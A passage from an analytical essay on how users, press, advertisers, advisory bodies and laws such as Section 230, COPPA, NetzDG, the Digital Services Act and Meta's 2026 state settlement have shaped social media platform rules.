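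Wikipedia is an exception that the theory allows for. When Wales reacted to the Fox News report, the editors overruled him. Their early victory over advertising also means that Wikipedia has no advertisers to boycott it, a form of outside pressure that later influenced other platforms.

### How well the theory holds up

The dated revolts that Steinsson describes, together with the last Facebook vote, can be set out by the age of the platform:

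| Year | Platform and its age | What users wanted | Did they get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Wikipedia, 1 | No advertising | Yes |
| 2006 | Facebook, 2 | Privacy in the News Feed | Partly |
| 2006 | Wikipedia, 5 | Less perceived liberal bias | No |
| 2007 | Digg, 3 | Restore the deleted posts | Yes |
| 2007 | Facebook, 3 | An end to Beacon | Partly |
| 2009 | Facebook, 5 | The old terms of service | Yes |
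| 2009–10 | Wikipedia, 8–9 | Limits on the founder's power | Yes |
| 2010 | Facebook, 6 | Private friend lists and interests | Partly |
| 2010 | Digg, 6 | The old version of the site | No, and many left |
| 2012 | Facebook, 8 | Keep the vote | No |
| 2015 | Reddit, 10 | The chief executive's resignation | Yes |
| 2021 | Reddit, 16 | An administrator's dismissal | Yes |
| 2023 | Reddit, 18 | No new API charges | No |

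Users won at least something in six of eight cases on platforms up to six years old, and in three of five on older ones. With so few cases, this pattern is very weak and gives little support to the idea that a platform's age matters by itself. Steinsson could fairly reply that the late winners were Wikipedia's editors and Reddit's moderators, who held institutional power. But Facebook is then the only one of the four platforms where users without such power clearly lost influence as it grew. Facebook was also becoming a listed company under closer regulation at the time, so the effect of growth is hard to isolate.

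The choice of cases adds to the difficulty. Steinsson picked the four platforms because they were important, understudied and varied, and argues that random selection is poorly suited to case studies. That is a reasonable way to develop a theory, but three of the four are famous survivors and the other is a famous collapse. The comparison includes no young platforms that ignored their users and prospered, and no platforms that gave in to every demand and lost their users anyway. Either kind would count against the theory.

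Steinsson also judges success and failure after the outcome is known. This is a particular problem for the claim that users keep power by securing it in institutions, because the claim cannot be wrong if an institution counts as pro-user only when users go on winning. In 2009 Facebook's voting system looked like an institution that secured users' power. The director of Privacy International called it an unprecedented step towards democratization, while warning that "the devil will be in the detail", and a founder of the protest group hoped other services would copy it.

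To test it, researchers would need to say in advance which arrangements should last. Based on the four cases, they could ask whether a small, committed group can use the power and whether the company can take it back. A few dozen Wikipedia editors can start a fork, and nobody can stop them. Reddit's moderators can close their forums without asking anyone, but the company can replace them. Facebook's vote needed hundreds of millions of people, and Facebook could abolish it by the same procedure.

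## Press coverage, advertisers and advisory bodies

Steinsson noticed that Reddit and Facebook often did for journalists and advertisers what they had refused to do for their own users. The rules under dispute were fairly new. For *The New Governors*, Klonick (2018) interviewed people who had run content moderation at Facebook and YouTube. When Dave Willner joined Facebook's moderation team in 2009, it worked from one page of things to delete, "things like Hitler and naked people". Charlotte Willner, who had started a year earlier, remembered being trained mostly to remove anything that made her feel bad. A ten-person team at YouTube had a similar page in 2006.

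Such loose instructions worked while most of Facebook's moderators and users were American college students. Then the site spread abroad, and Facebook began to outsource moderation and set up a team in Hyderabad, India. Dave Willner thought that even forty students told to delete racist posts would disagree about which ones were racist. In 2009 he drafted about 15,000 words of rules based on things a moderator could observe. Under a later test for credible threats, moderators removed a post if it named any three of a time, a place, a method and a target. By the time Klonick wrote, the internal rules were more than 80 pages long.

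The one-page list would have been very easy to change, but outsiders could not read it because Facebook had not yet published any community standards. Once it did, campaigners had a text to object to, but by then each change had to reach moderators in several countries. Secrecy therefore made Collingridge's dilemma worse, since outsiders lacked knowledge that insiders already had.

Klonick found that the companies removed violent and obscene posts mainly to protect their advertising revenue. Users may leave if they see too much of this material, or stop trusting the site if it removes too much. Press coverage tended to change policy when many users acted together or a public figure became involved. In 2016 Facebook removed a Norwegian author's post of a famous Vietnam War photograph, which shows a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack. It also removed copies posted by a newspaper editor and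 Norway's prime minister. Hours after the editor published a protest on his front page, Facebook promised to change its rules. Moderators had probably already removed the picture thousands of times when less prominent people posted it.

### Does bad press change the rules?

Researchers have since tested this connection statistically. They collected articles about Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from 26 British and American news outlets, covering 2005 to the start of 2021. They kept 19,560 that dealt with the companies' own conduct and named one of the companies in the headline. A language program that was right about 80 per cent of the time classified about a third of these articles as critical, most of them about Facebook. The researchers also recorded 252 substantial changes to the platforms' terms, privacy policies and community rules.

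The researchers used survival analysis, a method used in medicine to study how long patients go before an event such as a relapse. Here the event was a platform's next rule change. They added up the negative coverage since the last change and tested whether a larger total brought the next change sooner. Each extra unit of negative coverage raised the chance of a change at any given moment by 6 per cent. These increases compound, so ten units would raise it by about 79 per cent. The effect was strongest in the first three months after a change and lasted for about 32 weeks.

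A company's profits made no significant difference to the effect of negative coverage, and criticism of its policy decisions had no more effect than other criticism. Each unit increase in news of regulatory action was associated with a 13 per cent lower chance of a change, which seems odd. But the researchers measured regulatory pressure by counting articles, many of which probably also counted as negative coverage, so the two effects are hard to separate.

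The study shows an association between bad press and rule changes, but a scandal could cause both. The researchers found that rule changes did not lead to bad press in the following weeks. The study also counts changes without judging whether they helped, which is a more serious limitation for campaigners. A stricter rule on threats and a looser rule on personal data each count as one change. Individual campaigns are better evidence of whether outsiders got what they asked for.

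### Violence against women on Facebook, 2013

In May 2013 a coalition of women's groups demanded that Facebook treat posts that glorified or trivialized violence against women and girls as hate speech. *An Open Letter to Facebook* (Women, Action and Media, 2013) also asked the company to train moderators to remove such posts and to understand how harassment affects women differently. Facebook already prohibited racist and antisemitic hate speech, but it left up many pages that joked about rape, often under the label "controversial humor".

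Private contacts had achieved little beyond individual removals. Soraya Chemaly, one of the organizers, emailed Sheryl Sandberg in 2012 and got an immediate reply and an introduction to Facebook's head of global policy. Yet moderators later left a video of a gang rape online for more than three weeks, despite repeated requests to remove it. According to Quartz's *The unsafety net*, which Chemaly co-wrote, the video came down only after the writers alerted someone on Facebook's Safety Advisory Board.

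The campaign then turned to advertisers whose brands appeared beside the pages. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Facebook cracks down on hate speech against women*, supporters sent them more than 60,000 tweets and 5,000 emails in about a week, and more than a dozen companies withdrew their advertising. Facebook was talking to the organizers within days, and on 28 May, a week after the letter, it admitted that its systems had failed.

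Facebook promised to revise its guidelines with help from lawyers and interest groups, improve its training, and make people who posted such material take responsibility for it. The BBC's *Facebook bows to campaign groups over 'hate speech'* reports that Nissan, the best-known advertiser to leave, returned a day later.

A week is very fast, but that was how long Facebook took to make a promise, not to keep it, and it had known about such posts since at least 2012. Nissan also gave up its leverage before anyone could see whether Facebook would follow through. Still, Facebook kept much of the promise for at least a year. By late 2014 it had dropped the "controversial humor" label and officially recognized gender-based hate, and its staff were still working with the coalition. Enforcement was slower to improve. In the Quartz article, Cindy Southworth, a member of the Safety Advisory Board, described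 the teams handling these cases as "just swamped".

Jillian York of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that the campaign would encourage other interest groups to seek censorship of posts they disliked. The law professor Danielle Citron pointed out that threats also silence people by driving women offline. Citron's point justifies this campaign's demands, but York's worry about the method still applies, because advertisers can press for a bad rule just as effectively as for a good one.

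### Real names, 2014 to 2015

The pledge to make people stand behind their posts fitted Facebook's requirement that users go by the name their friends and family know. In 2014 that requirement caused trouble for drag queens. Someone reported several hundred of their accounts as fake, and Facebook asked the owners to verify their identities, but the performers wanted to keep their stage names.

More than 36,000 people signed a petition against Facebook's name policy, and a San Francisco city supervisor joined the protest. Huddleston (2014) notes in *Victory for drag queens in their fight against Facebook* that a new rival, Ello, was reportedly receiving over 30,000 membership requests an hour. Within weeks Facebook's chief product officer, Chris Cox, apologized and promised a better way to verify names. Cox said the policy had never required legal names, so he was offering to enforce the existing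 rule properly.

A year later, campaigners said that Facebook was still removing people, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Does Facebook's 'real name' policy really protect its users?*. In October 2015 an international coalition, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), sent Facebook five requests. Schultz (2015), a Facebook executive, answered them one by one before the end of the month:

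| Request | Facebook's answer |
|---|---|
| Allow pseudonyms where a user's everyday name would be dangerous or local law requires it | No general right, but users could explain special circumstances |
| Require evidence from people who report a name | Yes, reporters would have to give more information |
| Let users confirm a name without government ID | Already possible, for instance with a library card or utility bill |
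| Explain how Facebook protects identity documents, and let users encrypt them | Encrypted storage, with deletion shortly after 30 days |
| Create a robust appeals process | More personal help, but no promise of a second review |

Schultz defended the basic rule by saying that bullying and other abuse was eight times more likely to come from people using names other than their own. The figure came from profiles that other users had reported and whose owners Facebook had then asked to verify their names. It probably exaggerates the danger, because people who used a pseudonym without bothering anyone would rarely appear in that group.

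Facebook began testing the new reporting and verification tools in the United States in December 2015, 14 months after Cox's apology. Writing for the company in *Community Support FYI*, Osofsky and Gage (2015) said it was firmly committed to the policy, "and it is not changing". ACLU of Northern California's *Facebook Commits to Changing Its Real Name Policy* says that Facebook "failed to act" after the 2014 protest. That is a little harsh, since the company had already widened the range of documents it accepted. In a later article, *Real Changes to Facebook's 'Real Name' Policy*, the group welcomed the tools but worried about asking vulnerable users for more information, which governments might then demand.

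The campaign changed how Facebook enforced the rule but left the rule in place. Ten years later, Meta added a further exception that lets people use a nickname in some groups (*New Facebook Update Gives Group Admins More Flexibility While Protecting Member Privacy*, 2025). Engadget's *Meta is bringing usernames to Facebook Groups* reports that group administrators must first enable nicknames, and connects the change with Meta's efforts to win users back. Commercial need may have influenced this change more than the earlier protest did.

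### The advertising boycott of 2020

Stop Hate for Profit used the same kind of pressure as the 2013 campaign, but on a much larger scale. Civil rights and internet safety groups had failed to change Facebook's policies by talking to the company, so in June 2020 they asked businesses to stop advertising on Facebook during July. The groups wanted stronger action against hate speech and a senior executive with civil rights expertise.

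After a week, nearly 100 brands, including Unilever and Verizon, had joined the Facebook advertising boycott. That Friday, Facebook announced a ban on hate speech in advertisements, as Advertising Law Updates' *Facebook Agrees to Prohibit Hate Speech in Ads* reports. The concession was small because most complaints were about users' posts. More than 1,000 advertisers eventually took part.

The boycott barely affected Facebook's revenue. Hsu and Lutz (2020) reported in The New York Times that the company had more than 9 million advertisers. The 100 largest spent an estimated $221.4 million in the first 29 days of July, 12 per cent less than the top 100 had spent a year earlier. That estimate probably missed much of their spending, because International Business Times reported that the top 100 accounted for 16 per cent of second-quarter revenue, or about $1 billion a month. But even a 12 per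 cent fall from $1 billion would have cost Facebook about $120 million, less than 1 per cent of its revenue for the quarter.

Facebook's revenue for the quarter was $21.47 billion, up 22 per cent from a year earlier. Growth was seven percentage points lower than in the same quarter of 2019, according to Fortune (2020), but 2020 was also a pandemic year. In Adweek's view, the move to online shopping had offset whatever damage the boycott did. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told staff in July that the advertisers would be back "soon enough". A Facebook executive said in eMarketer's *Despite media attention, this summer’s Facebook ad boycott* that most did return.

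These figures count against the theory that businesses gain power over a platform as it grows, since Facebook had become too large for a thousand advertisers to hurt it much. Yet in the following months it banned Holocaust denial, pictures of people in blackface and certain stereotypes about Jews, as another Fortune (2020) article notes. The boycott may have worked through Facebook's reputation, but Facebook was also facing a presidential election and an audit of its civil rights record, and might have made these changes anyway.

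### Warnings about Myanmar, 2013 to 2018

People who knew Myanmar warned Facebook early and in detail. In November 2013 the journalist Aela Callan met Elliot Schrage, the vice president who had overseen the last Facebook votes, to discuss hate speech and fake accounts there. In July 2014 a false rape accusation spread on Facebook before riots in Mandalay in which two people died. In 2015 David Madden, who ran a technology centre in Yangon, told staff at Facebook's headquarters that the platform risked playing the role in Myanmar that radio had played in the Rwandan genocide.

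Local groups wanted a quick way to report dangerous posts and more moderators who could read Burmese. Facebook translated its rules and supported a campaign against hateful speech, but in early 2015 it had only two Burmese-speaking reviewers. From August 2017, Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. In March 2018, the head of a United Nations fact-finding mission said social media had played a "determining role" in spreading hatred.

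The pressure became public in April 2018, when Zuckerberg credited Facebook's systems with stopping messages that incited violence in Myanmar and local groups replied in an open letter that they had found and reported the messages themselves. Zuckerberg apologized and promised dozens more Burmese-speaking reviewers. In August Facebook removed the accounts of the army's commander-in-chief and other officers. By the end of the year it had about 100 Burmese-speaking reviewers. It also acknowledged that it had not done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence.

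Facebook removed the army's accounts nearly five years after Callan's meeting, but gave the women's campaign its promise in a week. People foresaw the problem in Myanmar, but the remedy required hiring and local knowledge in a country that brought Facebook little revenue. For years, the people asking for it had no support from big advertisers and little from the foreign press. The statistical study of bad press covers only British and American outlets, and its researchers caution that platforms may pay less attention to criticism in smaller markets.

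### Standing arrangements

Campaigns have to attract attention again for each new problem. A permanent body could in principle raise problems sooner, as the Safety Advisory Board did with the video of the rape. How much such a body can achieve depends on what the company allows it to discuss, whether its advice is binding, and who can close it down.

The Global Network Initiative is the oldest of the main examples. Companies, universities and non-profits founded it in 2008 to protect privacy and free expression, partly in response to government demands for censorship. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo were founding members, and Facebook joined in 2013. Members accept outside assessments of how they handle government demands. These assessments regularly let outsiders see how the companies work internally, but they don't cover most disputes about what users post to one another. EFF resigned in 2013,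 arguing that secret American surveillance orders prevented companies from speaking frankly even to fellow members.

Twitter's Trust and Safety Council was easier to abolish. Twitter set it up in February 2016 with more than 40 organizations, which advised it on harassment, child safety and other matters. The council had grown to about 100 groups by December 2022, when Twitter dissolved it by email shortly before a scheduled meeting. Elon Musk had bought the company less than two months earlier. The council's advice had never been binding, and nothing obliged Musk to keep asking for it.

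Facebook's civil rights audit was more independent but temporary. Laura Murphy, a former ACLU official, led it from 2018 to 2020, after civil rights groups pressed for an outside review. During the audit Facebook banned praise for white nationalism and strengthened its rules against misleading people about how to vote. The final report, published during the boycott, acknowledged progress but severely criticized Facebook for leaving up posts by President Trump that the auditors thought broke its rules. In January 2021 Facebook appointed a vice president for civil rights, which partly met one of the boycott's demands. The auditors had no power to make Facebook carry out the rest of their recommendations.

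Outside researchers need data to find out whether a platform keeps its promises, and companies have often controlled access to it. In 2018 Facebook agreed to share data with academics through a project called Social Science One. The data arrived late, and in 2021 Facebook admitted that the data left out about half of its American users. In 2023 Twitter ended free access to its API, which many researchers had relied on. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists used to see which posts were spreading, and offered a replacement with stricter conditions for access. In the European Union, some researchers now have a legal right to data, but elsewhere they still depend largely on the companies' consent.

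Meta's Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020, has the firmest position of these bodies. Meta funds it through a trust, so the company can't simply cut the budget after an unwelcome decision. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. The Board's wider policy recommendations are advisory, though Meta must respond to them publicly. In December 2025 the Board reported that Meta had implemented 75 per cent of its more than 300 recommendations.

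This is a high proportion for advisory input, but it is the Board's own count and gives a request for clearer wording the same weight as a change to a major policy. A 2023 case shows the limits of the Board's power. The Board ordered Meta to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence, and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend him.

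### What survived January 2025

On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, Meta announced that it would end fact-checking in the United States and loosen its rules on hate speech. The new rules allowed users to call people mentally ill because of their sexual orientation or gender identity. Meta also deleted a ban on describing women as household objects or property. It said it would stop searching automatically for less serious violations and rely on users to report them.

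Some earlier gains survived, including the 2020 bans on Holocaust denial and blackface, and sex and gender remained protected characteristics. But the position the women's groups had won in 2013 was now weaker. LGBT users kept the easier name checks that followed the 2014 protest but lost some of their protection from insults.

Meta dropped rules that American conservatives had attacked, especially on gender, and kept the ban on Holocaust denial, which had broader political support. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued that the old restrictions had stopped people from saying things that politicians could say in Congress. When outsiders had won a rule does not explain whether it survived. Meta's responsiveness to outside pressure had helped campaigners win these rules, but it also left the rules vulnerable when different people gained influence over the company.

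The Oversight Board also survived, but it did not prevent or delay the announcement. In April 2025 it criticized Meta for making the changes hastily and called on the company to assess their effects on human rights. That request, like the Board's other policy recommendations, was not binding.

| Intervention | Source of influence | What changed | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's campaign, 2013 | Advertisers and users | Promise of stricter rules after 1 week | Gender still protected, with weaker rules since 2025 |
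| Real names, 2014–15 | Users, rights groups and a rival network | Apology within weeks, new tools tested after 14 months | Easier checks, but the rule stayed |
| Advertising boycott, 2020 | Advertisers and civil rights groups | Hate speech banned in advertisements within about 2 weeks, more bans later | Ban on Holocaust denial |
| Myanmar, 2013–18 | Private warnings, then the UN and the press | Army accounts removed after nearly 5 years | More Burmese-speaking reviewers by late 2018 |
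| Global Network Initiative, 2008 | Membership commitments | Outside assessments | The assessments, with a narrow remit |
| Twitter's council, 2016–22 | Advice | Regular consultation | Nothing formal |
| Civil rights audit, 2018–20 | Published findings | New voting rules and a civil rights executive | No continuing power for the auditors |
| Oversight Board, from 2020 | Binding rulings on posts, advice on policy | 75% of recommendations implemented, by its own count | The Board, though Meta can bypass it on policy |

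## Laws on social media, early and late

No law obliged Meta to keep the rules that campaigners had won, so it was able to drop them in January 2025. Laws can bind a company even when it no longer wants to listen to campaigners, but legislators have passed them at very different stages of the industry's development. The United States settled who is liable for users' posts in 1996 and set an age limit for collecting children's data in 1998, before any of today's large platforms existed. Most of the other important laws came after 2015, when the platforms already had hundreds of millions of users.

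### Section 230 and the Prodigy ruling

In 1991 a federal court held that CompuServe, an early online service, was not liable for a defamatory newsletter it carried, because it had not reviewed the contents. In May 1995 a New York court reached the opposite result for Prodigy, a rival that screened its bulletin boards, after an anonymous user accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud. The court treated Prodigy as the publisher, partly because it removed other posts. Together, the two rulings made moderating nothing the safest policy for an online service.

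At the time, the press ran many stories about "cyberpornography" reaching children. According to Lawfare, some members of Congress feared that the ruling would discourage services from blocking such material. A little over a month after the ruling, Chris Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced the bill that became Section 230. It gives online services two protections. Courts may not treat a service as the publisher of something another person posted, and a service is not liable for removing, in good faith, material it finds objectionable. According to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Section 230*, whoever wrote an illegal post remains liable for it, and so does a platform that helped to create it. The protections do not cover federal crimes or copyright.

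Congress understood the immediate problem well. In *47 USC 230's Legislative History*, Goldman reproduces the official report on the final bill, which lists overruling the Prodigy decision as a specific purpose. But nobody in 1995 could have known much about companies that use software to choose posts for billions of people and hold their attention.

The law was also partly the result of chance. Senator James Exon had proposed making it a crime to show indecent material to minors online, and 84 senators had voted for his amendment. Those senators would have struggled to explain a change of mind, so negotiators put both measures into the same act, according to Above the Law's *Author Of Section 230 Chris Cox Says All The Critics Are Wrong* (2020). In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down Exon's indecency ban on free speech grounds, but the shield remained in force.

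In 1997 a court of appeals interpreted Section 230 broadly. Someone had put Kenneth Zeran's phone number in advertisements on AOL for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing. Zeran received threatening calls and said that AOL was slow to remove the posts and failed to stop new ones. The court held that Section 230 protected AOL even though Zeran had complained to it. ITIF's *A Brief History of Section 230, With Patrick Carome* calls this the foundational case for how courts interpret the law. The judges could have made services liable for posts they knew about with little disruption to anyone, but the same decision ten years later would have disrupted much of the internet.

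### The benefits of Section 230 and the difficulty of amending it

Cox told the Senate Commerce Committee that Wikipedia, Yelp, eBay and many user reviews and educational videos depend on Section 230. He was defending his own law, but his argument is plausible. Wikipedia's volunteers need the law's protection as much as Facebook does. A site with millions of reviews can't check each one for defamation, and a small company might not survive even a lawsuit it won.

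The protection for removing posts has been just as useful. When women's groups asked Facebook to take down pages joking about rape, Facebook could agree without becoming liable for everything it missed. Under the Prodigy ruling, its lawyers would have had a reason to refuse.

It is harder to judge whether the shield had to be so broad. From 2000, European Union law protected a host only until it learned that something was illegal, and European forums and review sites still operated. Most of the largest platforms developed in the United States, but American companies also had more venture capital and a huge market with one main language.

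The law's beneficiaries now help to defend it. Cox (2022), in *Section 230 Retrospective*, lists civil libertarians such as the ACLU among the opponents of amending it, along with people who think responsible moderation would shrink or disappear without it. Many critics on the left complain that platforms remove too little, while many on the right complain that they remove too much. Cox (2020) notes that members of the 2019 to 2021 Congress introduced several bills to amend the law, all supposedly in keeping with its original purpose.

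Congress has made one major cut to Section 230, in 2018, when it removed part of the protection for sites that facilitate sex trafficking. Craigslist closed its personal advertisements within days, and sex workers said they had lost safer ways of finding and screening clients. Three years later, government auditors found that federal prosecutors had used the law's new offence only once. Defenders of Section 230 therefore had a good example of an amendment that caused disruption and achieved little.

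### COPPA and the age of 13

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires a website to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. The law was a response to marketing practices, after the Center for Media Education, a campaign group, reported in 1996 that websites were using games and prizes to get personal information from children. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, then surveyed 212 children's sites and found that 89 per cent collected personal information, while fewer than one in ten gave parents any control. Congress passed the law in 1998, and it took effect in 2000.

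The cutoff age of 13 was a compromise. An early version of the bill gave older teenagers some protection, but companies objected, and civil liberties groups worried that teenagers would need a parent's permission to look up sensitive subjects. Edward Markey, who helped write the law, later said he had known that 13 was too young but was the best he could get.

Thirteen then became the usual minimum age for joining social media. Congress had not discussed such a minimum, because social media hardly existed at the time. COPPA applies to services aimed at children and to those that actually know a user is under 13. The cheapest way for a general service to comply is to ban younger children and ask new users for their date of birth. Children can lie, and the company has a reason not to check closely, because it takes on legal duties once it knows a user is under 13. In 2011 Consumer Reports estimated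 that 7.5 million American children under 13 were using Facebook.

COPPA changed how companies treat data on services made for children. After a $170 million settlement in 2019, for example, YouTube stopped showing personalized advertisements on children's videos. But the law did not keep children off social media.

The FTC has updated its COPPA rules to cover, for example, photographs and location data, but only Congress can change the age threshold of 13. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for a package that would have extended privacy protection to everyone under 17. It also contained the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to take reasonable care in designing features that minors use. The House never voted on the package. Fortune (2026) reports that the safety act was still stalled two years later, although the campaign group Fairplay says more than three-quarters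 of senators support it. Products that did not exist when Congress set the threshold of 13, including ChatGPT, have since adopted it.

### The agreements of 2008

State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of American states, tried to protect older teenagers in the early years of social media. From 2006 they pressed MySpace over adults who used it to contact minors. In January 2008 MySpace signed a joint statement with the attorneys general of 49 states and the District of Columbia, and Facebook signed a similar one that May.

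MySpace promised to make teenagers' profiles private by default and respond to complaints within 72 hours. Facebook promised to warn minors who seemed to be giving personal details to an unknown adult. The attorneys general also wanted the companies to verify users' ages, but the companies agreed only to support a task force on the subject. About a year later, the task force reported that no available technology would solve the problem, and that young people were more likely to be bullied by their peers than to encounter adult predators.

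The timing was excellent, since Facebook was four years old and most American social networking took place on two sites. But the statements carried no fines, and nobody seems to have measured their effect on teenagers' safety. MySpace soon collapsed, and in 2013 Facebook began letting teenagers post publicly.

### The FTC's orders against Facebook

In December 2009 Facebook made public information that users had been able to keep private, and EPIC and other groups complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The resulting settlement, announced in 2011 and final in August 2012, was one the FTC could enforce. Facebook agreed not to override users' privacy settings without their express consent, to run a privacy programme, and to pay for outside audits every two years for 20 years.

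The FTC's order did not prevent the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Canada's privacy commissioner had warned in 2009 that Facebook gave app developers too much access to personal data. In 2014, with the order in force, a developer used that kind of access to collect information on up to 87 million people, most of whom had never used the app. An audit covering 2015 to 2017 nevertheless found Facebook's privacy controls effective. The FTC opened its investigation in March 2018, after newspapers published the story.

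In a July 2019 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 per cent of its previous year's revenue. It also had to set up a privacy committee on its board, and Mark Zuckerberg had to certify compliance personally. Two of the five commissioners voted against the deal, partly because it left Facebook's business of collecting data for advertising intact.

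Still, the commission could not have imposed such a penalty without the earlier order. It generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice, but it can fine one that breaks an order. A weak early duty may be worth having because it can allow a much stronger response later.

### Germany and the European Union

Germany moved quickly. In September 2015, as refugees arrived in large numbers, its justice minister set up a task force with Facebook, Google and Twitter to deal with illegal hate speech. The companies promised to review most complaints within 24 hours. A government-funded test in early 2017 found that YouTube removed 90 per cent of the illegal posts that ordinary users reported, Facebook 39 per cent and Twitter 1 per cent.

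Germany passed the NetzDG law in 2017, and it applied fully from January 2018. Large platforms had to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and most other illegal posts within seven days, or face fines of up to €50 million. In the first half of 2018, YouTube received complaints about roughly 215,000 items and removed 27 per cent of them. Facebook, whose complaint form was hard to find, received complaints about only 1,704 items and removed 362 of them. Germany later fined Facebook €2 million for underreporting complaints.

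The best evidence on behaviour comes from the economists Rafael Jiménez Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz, who found that posts about refugees became less hateful after the law. Anti-refugee crimes also fell more in places where far-right social media use had been higher, but only by about 1 per cent for each standard deviation of use. Critics had predicted that fear of fines would make companies delete lawful posts. The platforms rejected most complaints, which is evidence against the most extreme versions of this prediction, but outsiders could not check whether the removed posts were illegal.

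The European Union's Digital Services Act has since replaced most of NetzDG. It requires every platform to explain its removals and to let users appeal. Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks they create, submit to yearly audits and give approved researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The EU adopted the act in October 2022, and it has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023.

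Enforcement began slowly. In August 2024 TikTok permanently withdrew a scheme in the EU that rewarded people for watching videos, less than four months after the Commission opened an investigation. The first fine came in December 2025, when the Commission ordered X, formerly Twitter, to pay €120 million for misleading blue checkmarks, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers. In February 2026 the Commission provisionally found that TikTok's addictive design broke the law. The 2024 TikTok case is the clearest evidence of changed behaviour, but the feature had just launched in France and Spain, so TikTok had little to lose by giving it up.

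### Bans on under-16s

Australia's minimum-age law, passed in November 2024, puts the duty on platforms and does not punish children or parents. Since 10 December 2025, a platform that fails to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts can be fined up to A$49.5 million. By early 2026, Denmark and France were planning limits at 15, and Spain at 16.

Australian officials said in January 2026 that platforms had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, a large number in a country with roughly 2.5 million children between 8 and 15. But one child may hold several accounts, and the figure does not show how many children opened new ones with a false age. The ban clearly changed what the companies did, but the figure is much weaker evidence about children's sleep or mental health.

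### Meta's settlement with the states

The American states returned to court in October 2023, alleging that Meta had designed Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use and had lied about the risks. They focused on Meta's own conduct because Section 230 protects the company from most claims about users' posts. They also accused Meta of violating COPPA by collecting data from children under 13 (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026).

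In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child, according to The Star's *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026). In June the judge in the states' case against Meta refused to end it before trial (California Attorney General's *Ahead of Meta Trial, Attorney General Bonta Secures Critical Win* (2026)). The trial opened on 18 August, and Meta settled eight days later, before Zuckerberg had testified, without admitting wrongdoing.

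Meta will pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories $12.19 billion over ten years, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). The total rises to $17.1 billion if its rivals accept similar terms and payments, and a separate deal with Texas brings it to about $18 billion. PBS puts Meta's 2025 revenue at $201 billion, so the guaranteed payments average about 0.6 per cent of that revenue a year.

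The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) sets out the main terms for users under 18:

| Subject | What Meta must do now | If rivals agree to similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use | Two-hour limit that only a parent can lift | One hour |
| Night | No access from midnight to 6 a.m. unless a parent allows it | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
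| Notifications | Blocked from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and in school hours | No change |
| Likes and filters | Hide the number of likes and ban cosmetic-surgery filters | No change |
| Feed | Offer a feed without personalized recommendations | No change |
| Harmful content | Answer 90% of teenagers' reports within six hours | No change |

Within a year Meta must also be able to tell children under 13, teenagers and adults apart to a set standard of accuracy. The attorneys general had asked for something similar in 2008, but their request led to a task force rather than a requirement.

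Meta's settlement gives an outside auditor access to its staff, systems and raw data. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, who expects the reports to stay confidential, so parents could not use them to judge the platforms. Jennifer King of Stanford pointed out that the settlement does not change infinite scroll.

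Most of the terms are too new to have produced results, and many begin only in 2027. But researchers have estimated the most these terms could achieve. *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta* (Spangler, 2026) describes a letter in the Journal of the American Medical Association that applied the new limits to past records of teenagers' app use. Meta's apps accounted for 19.7 per cent of the time these teenagers spent on five major platforms. The two-hour limit would have affected 7.7 per cent of them, compared with 63.1 per cent if it had covered all five platforms together. On late nights, the midnight block would have prevented 10 minutes of use on Meta's apps, or 37 minutes if it had covered all five platforms.

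Even these small effects depend on nobody moving to another app when Meta's apps close. But the new limits are stronger than Meta's earlier tools because only a parent can lift them. PBS reports that very few teenagers used Instagram's reminder to take a break when it was optional, and after Meta turned it on by default they could swipe it away.

The settlement is meant to deal with the rivals by paying the states to cooperate. Daphne Keller, an expert on platform law, could find no precedent for a company paying officials a "bounty" to impose rules on its competitors. In *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, Keller (2026) adds that TikTok settled with Alabama a month later on weaker terms. Alabama receives $116.2 million now and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle with TikTok, so Alabama has an interest in their settling too.

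Keller also objects to how the states made these rules. The First Amendment's protection of free speech prevents states from passing many of the child safety laws they want, and a settlement lets them get similar results in private. The teenagers who lose access at midnight had no chance to object. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, reports that other critics also doubted the terms would have survived in court as a law. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's online safety, replied that the deal contains many protections her group had been seeking across the country. Both points seem right. States may have had no other quick way to get these limits while Congress did nothing, but the people affected still had no say in them.

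### Was the law too late?

The delay between the first warning and a binding duty varies a great deal:

| Law or order | Early documented warning | Binding duty | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 230 | Prodigy ruling, 1995 | 1996 (a protection, not a duty) | Under 1 year |
| COPPA | Center for Media Education, 1996 | 2000 | 4 years |
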